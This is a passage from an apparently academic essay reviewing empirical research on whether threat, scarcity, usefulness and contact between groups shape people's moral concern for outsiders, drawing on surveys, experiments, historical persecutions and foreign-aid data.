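Nearly all of this research concerns voters in places harmed by an economic change, including many who had lost nothing themselves but could see the losses around them. Cheap imports and robots also made some people richer, such as the owners of firms that moved production to China. None of these studies measured whether these people became more generous to outsiders as their wealth grew.

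The closest thing to evidence about them is data on political donations. Autor and colleagues examined gifts of more than $200 to congressional candidates, which relatively few Americans make. Donations from liberals grew much faster in districts more exposed to import competition than elsewhere, and donations from conservatives probably did too, but donations from moderates did not. Donors need not live in the district or have lost money there. People who are not in difficulty may therefore take sides more strongly when others are, and the shock alone does not predict which side they take.

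## Direct tests of whether threat and scarcity narrow moral concern

Votes, persecutions and prejudice are only indirect evidence about moral concern. Someone can dislike immigrants and still think it wrong to let them starve, or have nothing against them and not care if they do. To test whether threat and scarcity narrow moral concern, researchers have to measure that concern directly.

### Measuring a moral circle

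Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale for this purpose. It lists 30 people, animals, plants and places, and participants put each one in one of four rings:

- Inner circle (3 points): it deserves the highest moral concern, and the participant feels personally responsible for its treatment.
- Outer circle (2 points): it deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of duty.
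- Fringes (1 point): it deserves minimal concern, and the participant has no duty towards it.
- Outside (0 points): concern for it would be extreme or nonsensical.

The total therefore runs from 0 to 90. The 30 entities form ten groups of three, and each group can contribute up to 9 points. The outgroup, for example, consists of a foreign citizen, a member of the opposing political party and somebody with different religious beliefs. The table compares the average scores of 117 Americans in the first study with those of two invented people:

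| Group of three | American average | First invented person | Second invented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ingroup, such as a co-worker | 6.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Revered people, such as a charity worker | 5.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Stigmatised people, such as a refugee | 5.4 | 9 | 0 |
| Outgroup | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Villains, such as a murderer | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| More sentient animals, such as a chimpanzee | 3.9 | 0 | 9 |
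| Less sentient animals, such as a bee | 2.6 | 0 | 9 |
| Plants, such as a rose bush | 2.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Environment, such as a coral reef | 3.5 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 44.2 | 45 | 45 |

The first invented person gives full concern to everyone except villains, and none to nature. The second cares about family, friends, animals, plants and landscapes, but no other people. Both get the same total, which is close to the American average. A change in the total could therefore come just as easily from a change in concern for coral reefs as from a change in concern for foreigners.

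Scores on the scale are somewhat related to behaviour. In one study by Crimston and colleagues, each extra point raised the odds that a participant would join a letter-writing campaign for an animal-rights organisation by about 6 per cent, though the estimate was only just statistically significant.

### Do people in safer and richer countries have wider circles?

In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) gave the scale to 6,665 university students in 41 samples, from countries including Uganda, Pakistan, Japan and the Netherlands. The average score was 45.9, again about the middle of the scale. Only about 4 per cent of the variation was between countries rather than between students in the same country.

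The researchers expected that people might need a decent quality of life before they could widen their moral circles, and that crime might narrow them. But national income per head, an index of prosperity, democracy and the homicide rate all failed to predict students' scores, and the estimates for income and prosperity were slightly negative. All four estimates are imprecise, partly because rich countries also tend to be prosperous and democratic, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, only 4 per cent of the variance in scores was between countries, which limits how large any such effect could be among these students. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the standard deviation between countries was about √0.04 × 13.2, or 2.6 points. Even if wealth explained every difference between countries, students in a country one standard deviation richer would score only 2.6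 points higher on a 90-point scale.

Within countries, students who agreed more strongly that they trusted most other people had wider moral circles, and those who saw a larger gap between the richest and the poorest had narrower ones. Both associations were small, with scores differing by less than one point for each unit of trust or perceived gap. The results fit the idea that inequality reduces trust, and that people who trust others less also care about fewer people. But actual income inequality did not predict scores. Kirkland and colleagues also write that trust predicted wider circles between countries, but their main estimate of that association cannot be distinguished from zero. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already care about strangers may find it easier to trust them.

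In their luxury-good hypothesis, Buchanan and Powell claim only that security is necessary for inclusive morality to be widespread and stable. A rich country with narrow moral circles would not count against this, but a poor and dangerous country where wide circles are common would. Kirkland's results seem to include countries of the second kind. However, students in poor countries often come from comfortable families, so a student in Kampala and one in Amsterdam may differ much less in security than their countries do. A single survey also cannot test whether wide circles are stable. Buchanan and Powell could add that even poor countries today have medicine, markets and police, and are therefore much safer than the ancestral environment. That would reconcile the hypothesis with Kirkland's results, but the hypothesis could then no longer explain differences among modern societies.

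Representative samples also fail to support the idea that scarcity narrows moral concern. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between a stranger from their own country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a neighbour or someone of the same religion. Another question asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. On average, the more distant person's share ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, and people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial.

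Respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers measure impartiality between other people rather than willingness to give anything up. Another problem is that, in the question about foreigners, respondents had to assume that both recipients had the same standard of living. *How to properly measure moral universalism* argues that people may then imagine a stranger from a country about as rich as their own, who seems less distant than one from a poor country.

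Cappelen and colleagues found a more consistent link with democracy. People who had lived under democracy for longer were more impartial, and migrants from more democratic countries were more impartial than other migrants living in the same place. This makes political institutions a better candidate than wealth for explaining wider concern, although Kirkland and colleagues found no link with democracy among students.

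Relative poverty within a country does not seem to matter much either. In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (2023), Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues asked 50,396 people in 67 countries to place themselves on a ladder from the worst off in their society to the best off. Their position was almost unrelated to the size of their moral circle, with a standardised coefficient of 0.01 in the full sample and −0.02 in the 28 nationally representative samples. When asked about hypothetical donations, people lower on the ladder said they would give slightly more to charity.

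The political scientist Christian Welzel reaches a conclusion closer to Buchanan and Powell's. In *Do Moral Capacities Change With Improving Living Conditions?*, he compares answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs, with data on how they live. He places people's outlooks on a scale from submissive to emancipatory and finds that societies move along it as conditions change. His book *Freedom Rising* (2013) argues that when people no longer worry about survival, they put more value on free choice and equal opportunity, including for women and gay people.

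Welzel's evidence has an advantage over Kirkland's because it follows societies over time and covers whole populations rather than students. But education and political freedom often increased along with security, so it is hard to tell which of the three mattered. Emancipatory values are also only partly about outsiders. Someone may want the freedom to divorce and equal pay for women in their own country without caring what happens to foreigners. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if security makes people more liberal towards members of their own society but does little to increase their concern for outsiders.

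### Experiments with scarcity and fear

Very few experiments have tested this directly by making people feel threatened or poor and then measuring the size of their moral circles. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* notes that researchers have mostly studied lasting differences between people or societies and paid less attention to circumstances that might change a person's circle. Most of the relevant experiments measure something related, such as giving, cheating or punishment.

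*Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reviews some of the studies closest to a direct test. People were more likely to deny animals moral standing when the animals' habitat was on economically valuable land. Competition over scarce resources and reminders of death both led people to favour their own group. But the review also reports that trivial changes to a task can have similar effects. People asked which entities to exclude from their moral circle had larger circles than people asked which to include. People asked for three examples of entities that deserve concern had larger circles than people asked for 15. If the wording of a task can change the size of the circle this easily, a small change after a frightening story is weak evidence that people's moral commitments have changed.

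A more serious problem is that many experiments on scarcity do not replicate. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, repeated 20 scarcity studies online with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four replications produced statistically significant results, and three of those concerned financial or consumer decisions. Some of the original researchers objected, and in a *Correction* (2022) O'Donnell and colleagues withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's. They also acknowledged that two of the 20 original results had not been significant. The corrected analyses hardly changed the overall results.

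One of the 20 bears directly on moral concern. In 2015 Roux, Goldsmith and Bonezzi reported that reminders of scarcity made people more competitive, so that they gave less to others unless giving also benefited themselves. According to FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity*, an entry in a database of replications, the reminder had no overall effect when O'Donnell and colleagues repeated the study with more than 400 people. Participants' general preferences for dividing resources between themselves and others did predict the outcome. The database records the result as mixed rather than as a failure.

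By contrast, a meta-analysis of 44 studies with 6,921 participants, *Material Scarcity and Unethical Economic Behavior* (Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues, 2021), found that being short of money, being hungry or thirsty, and being reminded of scarcity all increased cheating and other dishonest behavior for gain, by 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations. Low social class, used as a sign of long-term scarcity, made practically no difference. If this is right, a sudden loss affects people's conduct more than a lifetime of having little, as one would expect if the response is momentary rather than developmental. Elbæk and colleagues report that publication bias does not explain their results. But O'Donnell and colleagues warn that selective reporting in the original studies can bias a meta-analysis, and their replications give reason to distrust the estimated effect of reminders in particular.

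In other experiments, insecurity made people judge wrongdoers more severely. For *A Lack of Material Resources Causes Harsher Moral Judgments*, researchers altered the scale on which participants reported their income, so that some of them felt poorer. Those participants condemned harmful acts, but not harmless offences, more harshly, apparently because they felt more vulnerable. *Social threat indirectly increases moral condemnation via thwarting fundamental social needs* reports a similar effect of social threats. But harsher judgment does not necessarily mean narrower moral concern, since someone may condemn a thief more severely out of concern for the victim.

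In the two experiments in *When resources run short*, people who experienced scarcity spent less on punishing someone who had treated a third person unfairly, and the effect was still present two months later. They may have cared less about the victim, or just been more reluctant to give up their tokens.

### Why scarcity can have opposite effects

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, propose an explanation for these mixed results. Scarcity draws people's attention to what they lack, and worrying about it leaves them less capacity for careful thought, so they fall back on habits, emotions and expectations about how others will behave. Whether this makes them kinder depends largely on whether kindness would help them get what they lack.

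Their example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, which had opposite effects on people depending on what they missed most. People who mainly missed their freedom were less willing to cooperate in an economic game, or to give up time outdoors so that the lockdown could end sooner for everyone. People who mainly missed company were more willing to do both, since cooperating is a way to reconnect with others.

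Most of the studies that Civai and colleagues review found that scarcity makes people favour their own group more. People who feel short of money, for instance, give more to local charities than to international ones. But Thai rice farmers favoured their own group more after the harvest, when they had plenty, than before it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers did so more during the harvest than before. The luxury-good hypothesis predicts the opposite. Civai and colleagues suggest that in fairly uniform farming communities, insiders and outsiders go through the same lean months and may need each other's help. Afghan farmers were less likely to punish unfair behaviour in the lean season, perhaps because they might soon need leniency themselves.

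On this explanation, scarcity can widen moral concern when people expect to depend on one another, and abundance can narrow it again. This is closer to the interdependence view than to the plasticity account.

Another limitation is that most of these experiments make fairly comfortable people feel deprived for a few minutes, when the question is what happens as people become more secure. A better test would give randomly chosen people lasting security, for example through a guaranteed income, and measure their moral circles several years later. No published experiment appears to have done this.

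### Wealth may strengthen whatever values people have

A different kind of luxury good appears in the work of Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*. They argue that as people get richer, their votes depend more on their values and less on their material interests. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a policy is

*U* = (1 − *w*) × *M* + *w* × *P*,

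where *M* is the voter's material payoff, *P* is how well the policy fits the voter's values, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with income.

The model does not assume that richer people have more inclusive values, and greater wealth can increase support for exclusion as well as inclusion. Suppose that one voter wants to feed refugees and another wants to expel them, and that each would lose 1 unit of *M* and gain 1 unit of *P* from their preferred policy. When *w* is 0.4, each voter's preferred policy is worth −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 to them, so neither supports it. When greater wealth raises *w* to 0.6, it is worth −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so each voter supports their preferred policy.

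To test the assumption about *w*, Enke and colleagues asked 1,198 American voters to divide 100 points among ten political issues by how much each affected their choice of candidate. Five issues were economic and five were social, including immigration and the treatment of minorities. In the 2023 version of their paper, people in the highest income category gave each social issue about 13 per cent more points than people in the lowest. In separate data on the 2016 election, Republican support differed between the most morally liberal and the most morally conservative voters by 60 percentage points in the richest third and 46 in the poorest third. Income was almost uncorrelated with how morally conservative people were.

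These are correlations, and the survey of 1,198 voters was not nationally representative. But they suggest a reason security and inclusion might go together in some places and not in others. If the pattern extends to an AI-empowered elite, wealth would give its members more freedom to act on the values they already had, whether or not those values included other people. It may not extend that far, because the survey's top income category began at $150,000 a year, and in the model each further rise in income adds less to the weight people put on their values.

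## People who are neither a threat nor of use

People may withdraw moral concern even from those who pose no threat to them. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, the psychologist Susan Opotow (1990) described moral exclusion as treating people as outside the boundary within which moral rules and considerations of fairness apply. In her theory, it can result from a lack of connection as well as from conflict. Planners who flood a valley to make a reservoir may have no quarrel with the families who fish there, but may never have thought of them as people whose losses count. Opotow (2001) added that people see those they exclude as psychologically distant and feel no constructive obligations towards them.

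*Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion* separates two attitudes that researchers had both called "moral exclusion". Some people believe that moral principles don't apply to a group, while others apply their principles and conclude that the group deserves bad treatment. A landlord who evicts a family as "parasites" thinks they deserve it, whereas the planners never ask what the fishing families deserve. Two experiments found evidence compatible with both attitudes, and preliminary evidence that they have different causes. Propaganda about dangerous enemies mainly encourages the landlord's attitude, so greater safety should reduce it, but it is much less clear why safety would change the planners' minds.

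### The useful beetle and the harmful beetle

Opotow tested her theory in 1993 by varying similarity, conflict and usefulness in what people read about a beetle. Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia describe the materials in *Justice seems not to be for all*. Participants read one of two versions of a textbook article. In one, the beetle pollinated plants and killed pests, which was worth $1 billion a year. In the other, it destroyed crops and stored grain, costing $1 billion a year. The conflict was over the beetle's habitat, which humans either clearly needed or might not need.

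Participants were more willing to protect the useful beetle, but they brought it within the scope of justice only when it was doubtful that humans needed its habitat. Similarity to humans made no difference by itself. When there was little conflict, though, participants who thought the beetle similar to humans were more likely to think that fairness applied to it. If people treat one another in the same way, their concern for others once a conflict ends will depend on whether they feel any connection to them.

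The experiment had no beetle that was neither useful nor harmful, so we cannot tell whether usefulness or harm explains the result. Harm would explain all of it if participants protected such a beetle as readily as the useful one, and usefulness would explain it if they treated the beetle like the pest.

A follow-up, *Predicting Protection* (Opotow 1994), is more informative about motives. It had 432 high-school students allocate a resource to a beetle. Students who thought the beetle needy were more likely to think that fairness applied to it, and protected it more for that reason. Usefulness also had a strong, direct effect on protection, which did not depend on whether students thought fairness applied. Protection based on usefulness is strategic. Protection based on need is more encouraging for people who have nothing to offer, since they would often be needy. But students who thought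 the beetle intelligent were less inclined to protect it, contrary to Opotow's expectation, so one should be careful about applying any of these results to humans.

### When the powerful need people alive

The Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) approached the problem from the material interests of the powerful. On his definition, one group exploits another when three conditions hold:

1. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
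2. This happens because the exploiters keep the exploited from owning or using certain productive resources, such as land.
3. Keeping them out lets the exploiters take the benefit of their labour.

Wright uses the term "nonexploitative economic oppression" for a relationship in which one group gains by shutting others out but makes no use of their labour. A landowner who drives peasants away to make room for sheep oppresses them in this way, whereas one who turns them into underpaid farmhands exploits them.

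Exploiters need the exploited to stay alive and keep working. They also need some cooperation, because workers always have some control over how hard they work, and supervising them is expensive. This gives even very poor workers some power. People who are merely in the way have no such power, and Wright argues that those who want their land can kill them without losing labour they need. He contrasts South Africa, where white settlers relied on Africans as tenants, farm labourers and miners, with North America, where settlers took the land but did not need Native Americans to work it. He concludes that settlers in North America could respond to resistance with genocide.

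The argument also predicts that the ideology of the powerful will depend on whether they need other people's labour. Exploiters need the people they exploit to accept their ideology, so it has to make some room for those people's interests. Oppressors who need no labour only have to ease their own consciences. Wright's example is the saying that the only good Indian is a dead one, which was meant for white settlers and has no equivalent about workers.

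The sociologist Aage Sørensen objected that taking the land was enough to set settlers and Native Americans against each other, so there was no need to mention labour. Wright accepted that both relationships produce deep conflict, but replied that only exploiters need to keep dealing with the other side. This seems right, though the two colonies he compared also differed in other ways. Epidemics killed a large share of Native Americans. Africans far outnumbered the settlers and were harder to defeat, which may have protected them as much as their labour did.

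A comparison within southern Africa avoids some of these problems. *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (Mohamed Adhikari, 2010) describes how Dutch-speaking farmers at the Cape destroyed the societies of the San, foragers whose land they wanted. The same farmers employed many Khoekhoe, who were experienced herders. They had a use for some San too, since the armed parties that killed San adults often took children home as servants.

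In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the Herero's usefulness did not protect them. Settlers wanted their labour, and Governor Theodor Leutwein opposed exterminating them partly for that reason. But after the Herero rebelled in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and issued an extermination order. The German government had the order withdrawn within months and then forced survivors to work in camps, where many more died. Estimates of the share of the Herero who died range from about half to four-fifths. The plasticity account explains this case better than Wright's does, because fear of the rebels outweighed the value of their labour.

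Northern Australia comes closer to a case where employers stopped needing people. Cattle stations there had long depended on Aboriginal stockmen. They paid the stockmen very little but often fed their families. In 1966 a federal tribunal ruled that the stockmen should get equal pay from the end of 1968. Many owners, who were also starting to use helicopters and fencing, dismissed the stockmen and sent their families away. The families went to government settlements, missions and camps on the edges of towns, and many came to live on welfare. Forty years earlier, police and settlers in the same territory had massacred Aboriginal people at Coniston. By the 1960s the law gave Aboriginal people more protection, so when they were no longer useful, they faced eviction and dependence rather than killing.

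Native Americans and the San had land that settlers wanted. A population with nothing the powerful wanted would not be oppressed in Wright's sense. But few populations could be in that position, because everyone takes up space and uses water, food and energy.

### Jewish lenders and traders

The history of Europe's Jews allows a more systematic test of whether usefulness protects people. During the Black Death, many Christians accused Jews of spreading the plague by poisoning wells, and massacred them. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found that towns where more people died of plague were less likely to persecute Jews. If fear or grief alone had caused the violence, one would expect the reverse. They attribute this to devastated towns' greater need for their remaining lenders and traders. The worst-hit towns might also have had too few healthy people left to organise a massacre. But among towns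 with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews had an important economic role, which supports the economic explanation.

In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (2019), Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali studied what happened when Jews lost such a role. Jews had an advantage in moneylending because the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest and because Jews were more literate than most Christians. The Reformation removed this advantage in Protestant areas. Using data on more than a thousand German cities, Becker and Pascali found that persecution became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, with the largest change in cities where Jews had already been moneylenders. Luther's violent writings against Jews don't easily explain why the rise was concentrated in those cities, though they might explain a general rise in Protestant areas.

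However, just as Christians came to need these moneylenders less, Christians who wanted to lend money gained a reason to get rid of them. Becker and Pascali emphasise the competition between the two groups of lenders. People replaced by machines would not compete with the machines' owners for work, so their position would only partly resemble that of the moneylenders.

A useful role can also make people targets. *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orhan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2020) examines pogroms in the Russian Empire and its successor states between 1800 and 1927. Crop failures caused pogroms only when they coincided with political turmoil, and then mainly in places where Jews dominated occupations such as moneylending and grain trading. In ordinary times, a farmer who couldn't repay a loan had reason to stay on good terms with a lender he would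 need again, and the lender had reason to give him more time. When the political order was collapsing, neither could count on future business, but the farmer still owed the money. Usefulness therefore protected Jews only while their neighbours expected to keep needing them. People with no economic role would lack that protection, though nobody would attack them to escape a debt.

### Why some states feed people they do not need

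The anthropologist Tania Li has studied people who have almost no economic role. In *Surplus Populations*, she describes highlanders pushed off their land on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. The World Bank, in its 2008 report on agriculture, expected people like them to move eventually from farms to factories, but many of the new factories were in China, out of the highlanders' reach. In *To Make Live or Let Die* (2009), Li argues that such people are not even a labour reserve, meaning workers whom employers might hire when business improves. She asks who would act to keep them alive, and why.

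Her answer compares India with Indonesia. In India, campaigners for a right to food took the government to the Supreme Court in 2001, and a 2005 law promised every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed about half a million people in 1965 and 1966, most of them communists or suspected communists. The killings destroyed the organisations that had pressed for land reform and left poor people with few ways to demand protection. On this account, the most important factor is whether anyone can organise on behalf of surplus people. It is not enough for the elite to feel safe, since Indonesia's rulers had little to fear from the left after destroying it.

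The Indian case doesn't show whether the poor were helped out of concern or because they had leverage. Poor Indians vote in large numbers, so politicians had a reason to listen, but many of the lawyers and economists behind the campaign had nothing to gain from it. The contrast between the countries is also less sharp than it looks. Indonesian governments have provided subsidised rice and cash payments, while India still has one of the world's highest rates of acute malnutrition among children, and a legal right to food doesn't feed people in districts where officials steal the grain.

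### How far aid reaches

Foreign aid goes to people who have no vote in the country that pays for it. Buchanan and Powell argue that the poverty of the world's worst-off people puts rich societies at no major disadvantage, because it mostly harms the poor themselves. If that is right, many recipients of aid are already neither dangerous nor useful to the people who pay for it.

Buchanan and Powell treat private giving as better evidence of concern than government aid, which may serve the donor's interests. They cite a 2013 index in which nearly half of people worldwide had helped a stranger, but the survey behind it counts any help to any stranger in the past month, including helping someone in the street. Gifts to distant people are a small part of charity. According to the annual survey *Giving USA*, about 6 per cent of the about $590 billion that Americans gave in 2024 went to international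 causes.

Government aid is larger. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, reported that the main donor governments gave about $212 billion in 2024, or 33 cents of every $100 of their combined national income. About $24 billion of that, or roughly 4 cents, was humanitarian aid, which includes famine relief. Some of the total is plainly strategic. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent when the country gets a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council. But countries without a seat get aid too, and an American programme that began in 2003 to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa, has saved an estimated 25 million lives.

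Foreign aid fell after the Cold War ended, from about 0.33 per cent of donors' income in 1992 to 0.22 per cent in 1997, which suggests that removing a threat is not enough to widen concern. Donors had budget problems in those years, but they also no longer had to compete with the Soviet Union for allies. Threat can reduce aid as well. In 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income to pay for defence. The United States cut its aid far more abruptly that year, though it faced no comparable new danger.

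The history of famine relief is just as uneven. In 1922 the American Relief Administration was feeding about ten million people a day in Soviet Russia, whose government was openly hostile to the United States. Congress had voted $20 million for this, partly because American farmers had more corn than they could sell. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, by contrast, the British government spent about £10 million on relief while a million people died. Britain was the richest country in the world, and the Irish were its own subjects. A decade earlier it had paid £20 million to compensate slave owners when it abolished slavery. Britain's safety and wealth evidently did not ensure that it would do as much for the starving Irish as it had done to free slaves overseas.

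### Hatred, indifference and neglect

Someone who hates a group wants its members to be worse off, while someone who is indifferent gives their welfare no weight. Neglect is conduct rather than a motive, and even people who care a little about others may neglect them if helping is too burdensome.

These differences are easy to express in numbers. Let *w* be the weight a person gives to a stranger's welfare relative to their own. Hatred means that *w* is negative, indifference that it is zero, and weak concern that it is slightly above zero. If helping costs *c* and is worth *b* to the stranger, the person helps when

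*w* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose a medical treatment costs a donor $100 and is worth $5,000 to the patient. A donor whose *w* is 0.01 values the patient's gain at $50 and does not pay. Neither does an indifferent person, so the patient dies in both cases. If the price falls to $20, the donor with weak concern pays and the indifferent one still does not. A person who hated the patient would refuse even if the treatment were free. People so rich that they hardly noticed the expense could therefore do a great deal of good even if their concern was weak. Indifferent people would not help however rich they were, and they would take the patient's land if it was worth having.

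People may also neglect others because they are not paying attention to them. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg reported in 2007 that the American government was less likely to send relief to the victims of a foreign disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games, when the news was full of sport. The victims were no more threatening and no less useful during the Games than at other times.

The plasticity account predicts that threat lowers the weight people give to outsiders' welfare (*w*), perhaps below zero, and that hatred should fade when people no longer perceive a threat. It does not predict whether *w* will then settle at zero or above it, because Buchanan and Powell treat safety as necessary but not sufficient for inclusion. The record of aid suggests that many people in rich countries give distant strangers some weight, but so little that they stop helping while the cost is still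 small.

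## Contact, segregation and what elites know of other people

Rich people may care little about distant strangers partly because they never meet any. Opotow thought that people can exclude others simply because they feel no connection to them, and the most direct way to create a connection is to bring people together. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice under the right conditions, an idea that psychologists call the contact hypothesis. His student Thomas Pettigrew later listed four conditions:

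- **Equal status:** people meet as equals, whatever their positions elsewhere.
- **Common goals:** they want the same result.
- **Cooperation:** they work together to get it.
- **Support from authority:** law, custom or the people in charge favour the contact.

A mixed football team can meet all four. A family and its cook do not meet as equals, however friendly they are.

### How much does contact help?

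Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006). According to a summary of the paper, people with more contact were less prejudiced in 94 per cent of the samples. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.215, so contact accounted for just under 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice (0.215² ≈ 0.046). Contact seemed to help even where Allport's conditions were missing.

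Tolerant people may seek out members of other groups, which would produce the same correlation. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore counted only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. In the 27 they found, contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, close to the 0.43 that Pettigrew and Tropp's correlation implies.

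This evidence was probably weaker than it looked, because less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. In the three studies with analysis plans published in advance, the average effect was only 0.016. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, by the economist Matt Lowe (2025), combined 41 experiments that researchers had registered beforehand, with 39,623 participants. The average effect of contact was 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Face-to-face contact that met all four of Allport's conditions had no larger effect.

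One reason the effect is small may be that people come to like the individuals they meet without changing their view of the group. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa randomly assigned Christian footballers displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams with three Muslims. Players from the mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and six months after the league ended they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. But they were not detectably more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and they felt no more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours. Similarly, a rich person might become devoted to a few poor people without becoming more concerned about the poor in general.

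### Poor classmates in elite schools

Only about 5 per cent of Lowe's experiments concerned socioeconomic status, so the best evidence on contact between rich and poor comes from two changes in education policy.

Many elite private schools in Delhi stand on land that the state leased to them cheaply on condition that they serve poorer people. In 2007 the government began to enforce this condition by requiring 395 private schools to reserve a fifth of their places, free of charge, for children from households earning less than about $2,000 a year. The rule applied only to new admissions, so younger year groups had poor classmates while older ones in the same schools had none. A few schools were exempt or complied a year late. *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao 2018) used these differences to study 2,362 rich children in 17 schools.

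Having poor classmates raised the share of rich children who gave up two weekend afternoons to help a charity from 24 to 37 per cent. In a dictator game, it made them give about 45 per cent more to an anonymous poor child at another school. They also gave 24 per cent more to an anonymous rich child, which suggests that their general sense of fairness had changed as well as their attitude to the poor.

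Rao also had the children choose between a faster poor child and a slower rich one as a teammate for a relay race. Only 6 per cent picked the slower rich child when the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older children, but almost a third did when it was 50 rupees. Having had poor classmates reduced this discrimination by 12 percentage points. Rao estimates that rich children without poor classmates would give up an average of 35 rupees to avoid having a poor teammate, compared with 2.6 rupees for those with poor classmates.

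Personal contact seems to have mattered a great deal in producing these changes. Some schools formed study groups in alphabetical order of first name, so chance largely decided which rich children worked with a poor one. This helps separate the effect of contact from other possible causes, such as teachers talking more about poverty. Having a poor study partner accounted for 70 per cent of the increase in rich children's willingness to play with poor children, and 38 per cent of the increase in their generosity towards them. The rich children's English scores fell slightly and they swore more, but their overall test results did not detectably change.

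These children were still in primary school, and it is unclear whether the effects would last into adulthood. *The Impact of Diversity on Distributive Perceptions and Preferences for Redistribution* (Londoño-Vélez, 2020) examined students at an elite Colombian university, where a new government scholarship raised the share of low-income students among new entrants from 7 per cent in 2014 to 33 per cent in 2016. The university still admitted students on their examination scores alone. More applications raised the score needed to get in, but this displaced very few rich students. The rich students had chosen their courses before anyone knew how many scholarship students would join them.

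Rich students who had entered a year before the scholarship students estimated, on average, that 33 per cent of Colombians were poor, when the true figure was about 36. Each additional percentage point of scholarship students among their classmates raised their estimate by 0.31 points. At that rate, an extra 10 points would have corrected the error almost exactly, but the effect shrank as the share of poor classmates grew. Going from none to 1 per cent had 2.5 times the effect of going from 10 to 11.

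Each additional point also raised support for taxing the rich by about 1.1 points, from 68 per cent. If rich students had cared only about their own money, learning how many people were poorer than them should have made them less keen on such taxes. Londoño-Vélez attributes the result to a concern for fairness, because students with more scholarship classmates were also more likely to say that the economic system does not give everyone an equal chance of escaping poverty.

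However, supporting a tax in a survey costs nothing, and these poor classmates were unusual because they had to score in the top 9 per cent in the national school-leaving examination to get the scholarship. Meeting talented people whom poverty has held back gives elites a good reason to support equal opportunity, but it may give them less reason to help people who have no prospect of succeeding by the elite's standards. An economically superfluous population might consist almost entirely of such people.

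### Seeing poor people without meeting them

Merely seeing poor people may make rich people less generous. For *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution* (2017), the political scientist Melissa Sands had an actor stand on streets in wealthy parts of Boston, dressed shabbily or smartly. A petitioner nearby asked passers-by to support an extra tax on incomes above $1 million. About 11 per cent signed when the actor looked well off and 7 per cent when he looked poor, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The drop was larger when the actor was white, from 14 to 6 per cent, and came mainly from white male passers-by. A petition about plastic bags showed no such drop, so people were not simply hurrying past the poor man.

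Sands had predicted the opposite result. She suggests that seeing a poor man of their own race made passers-by feel rich and think they might have to pay the tax, or that they blamed him for his poverty. In *Exposure to inequality reduces support for 'millionaire's tax'* (2017), she noted that the encounter was brief and that repeated exposure might reverse the effect.

In an experiment, the political scientist Ryan Enos sent Spanish speakers to wait for commuter trains near Boston over several days, among mostly white passengers who did not know about the experiment. The passengers became more supportive of restricting immigration, although they had only seen or overheard the Spanish speakers. EGAP's *Attitudes Towards Immigrants Among Boston-area Commuters*, a summary from a network of researchers, says that such hostility tends to diminish with repeated exposure.

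Visible inequality seems to affect poor people differently. In *Local exposure to inequality raises support of people of low wealth*, Sands and Daniel de Kadt report that poor South Africans were more willing to sign a petition to tax the wealthy when an expensive car was parked nearby. Brief encounters could therefore increase disagreement between rich and poor about redistribution, whereas sharing a classroom seems to reduce it.

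### Does contact work when people feel threatened?

Mixed schools and other forms of contact between groups may improve attitudes about as much where people fear one another as where they do not. *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice* (Van Assche, Swart and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on 63,945 people from 34 studies in 19 countries, though not every study measured threat. The standardised association between contact and favourable attitudes was 0.19 among people who felt highly threatened by the other group and 0.18 among those who felt little threat.

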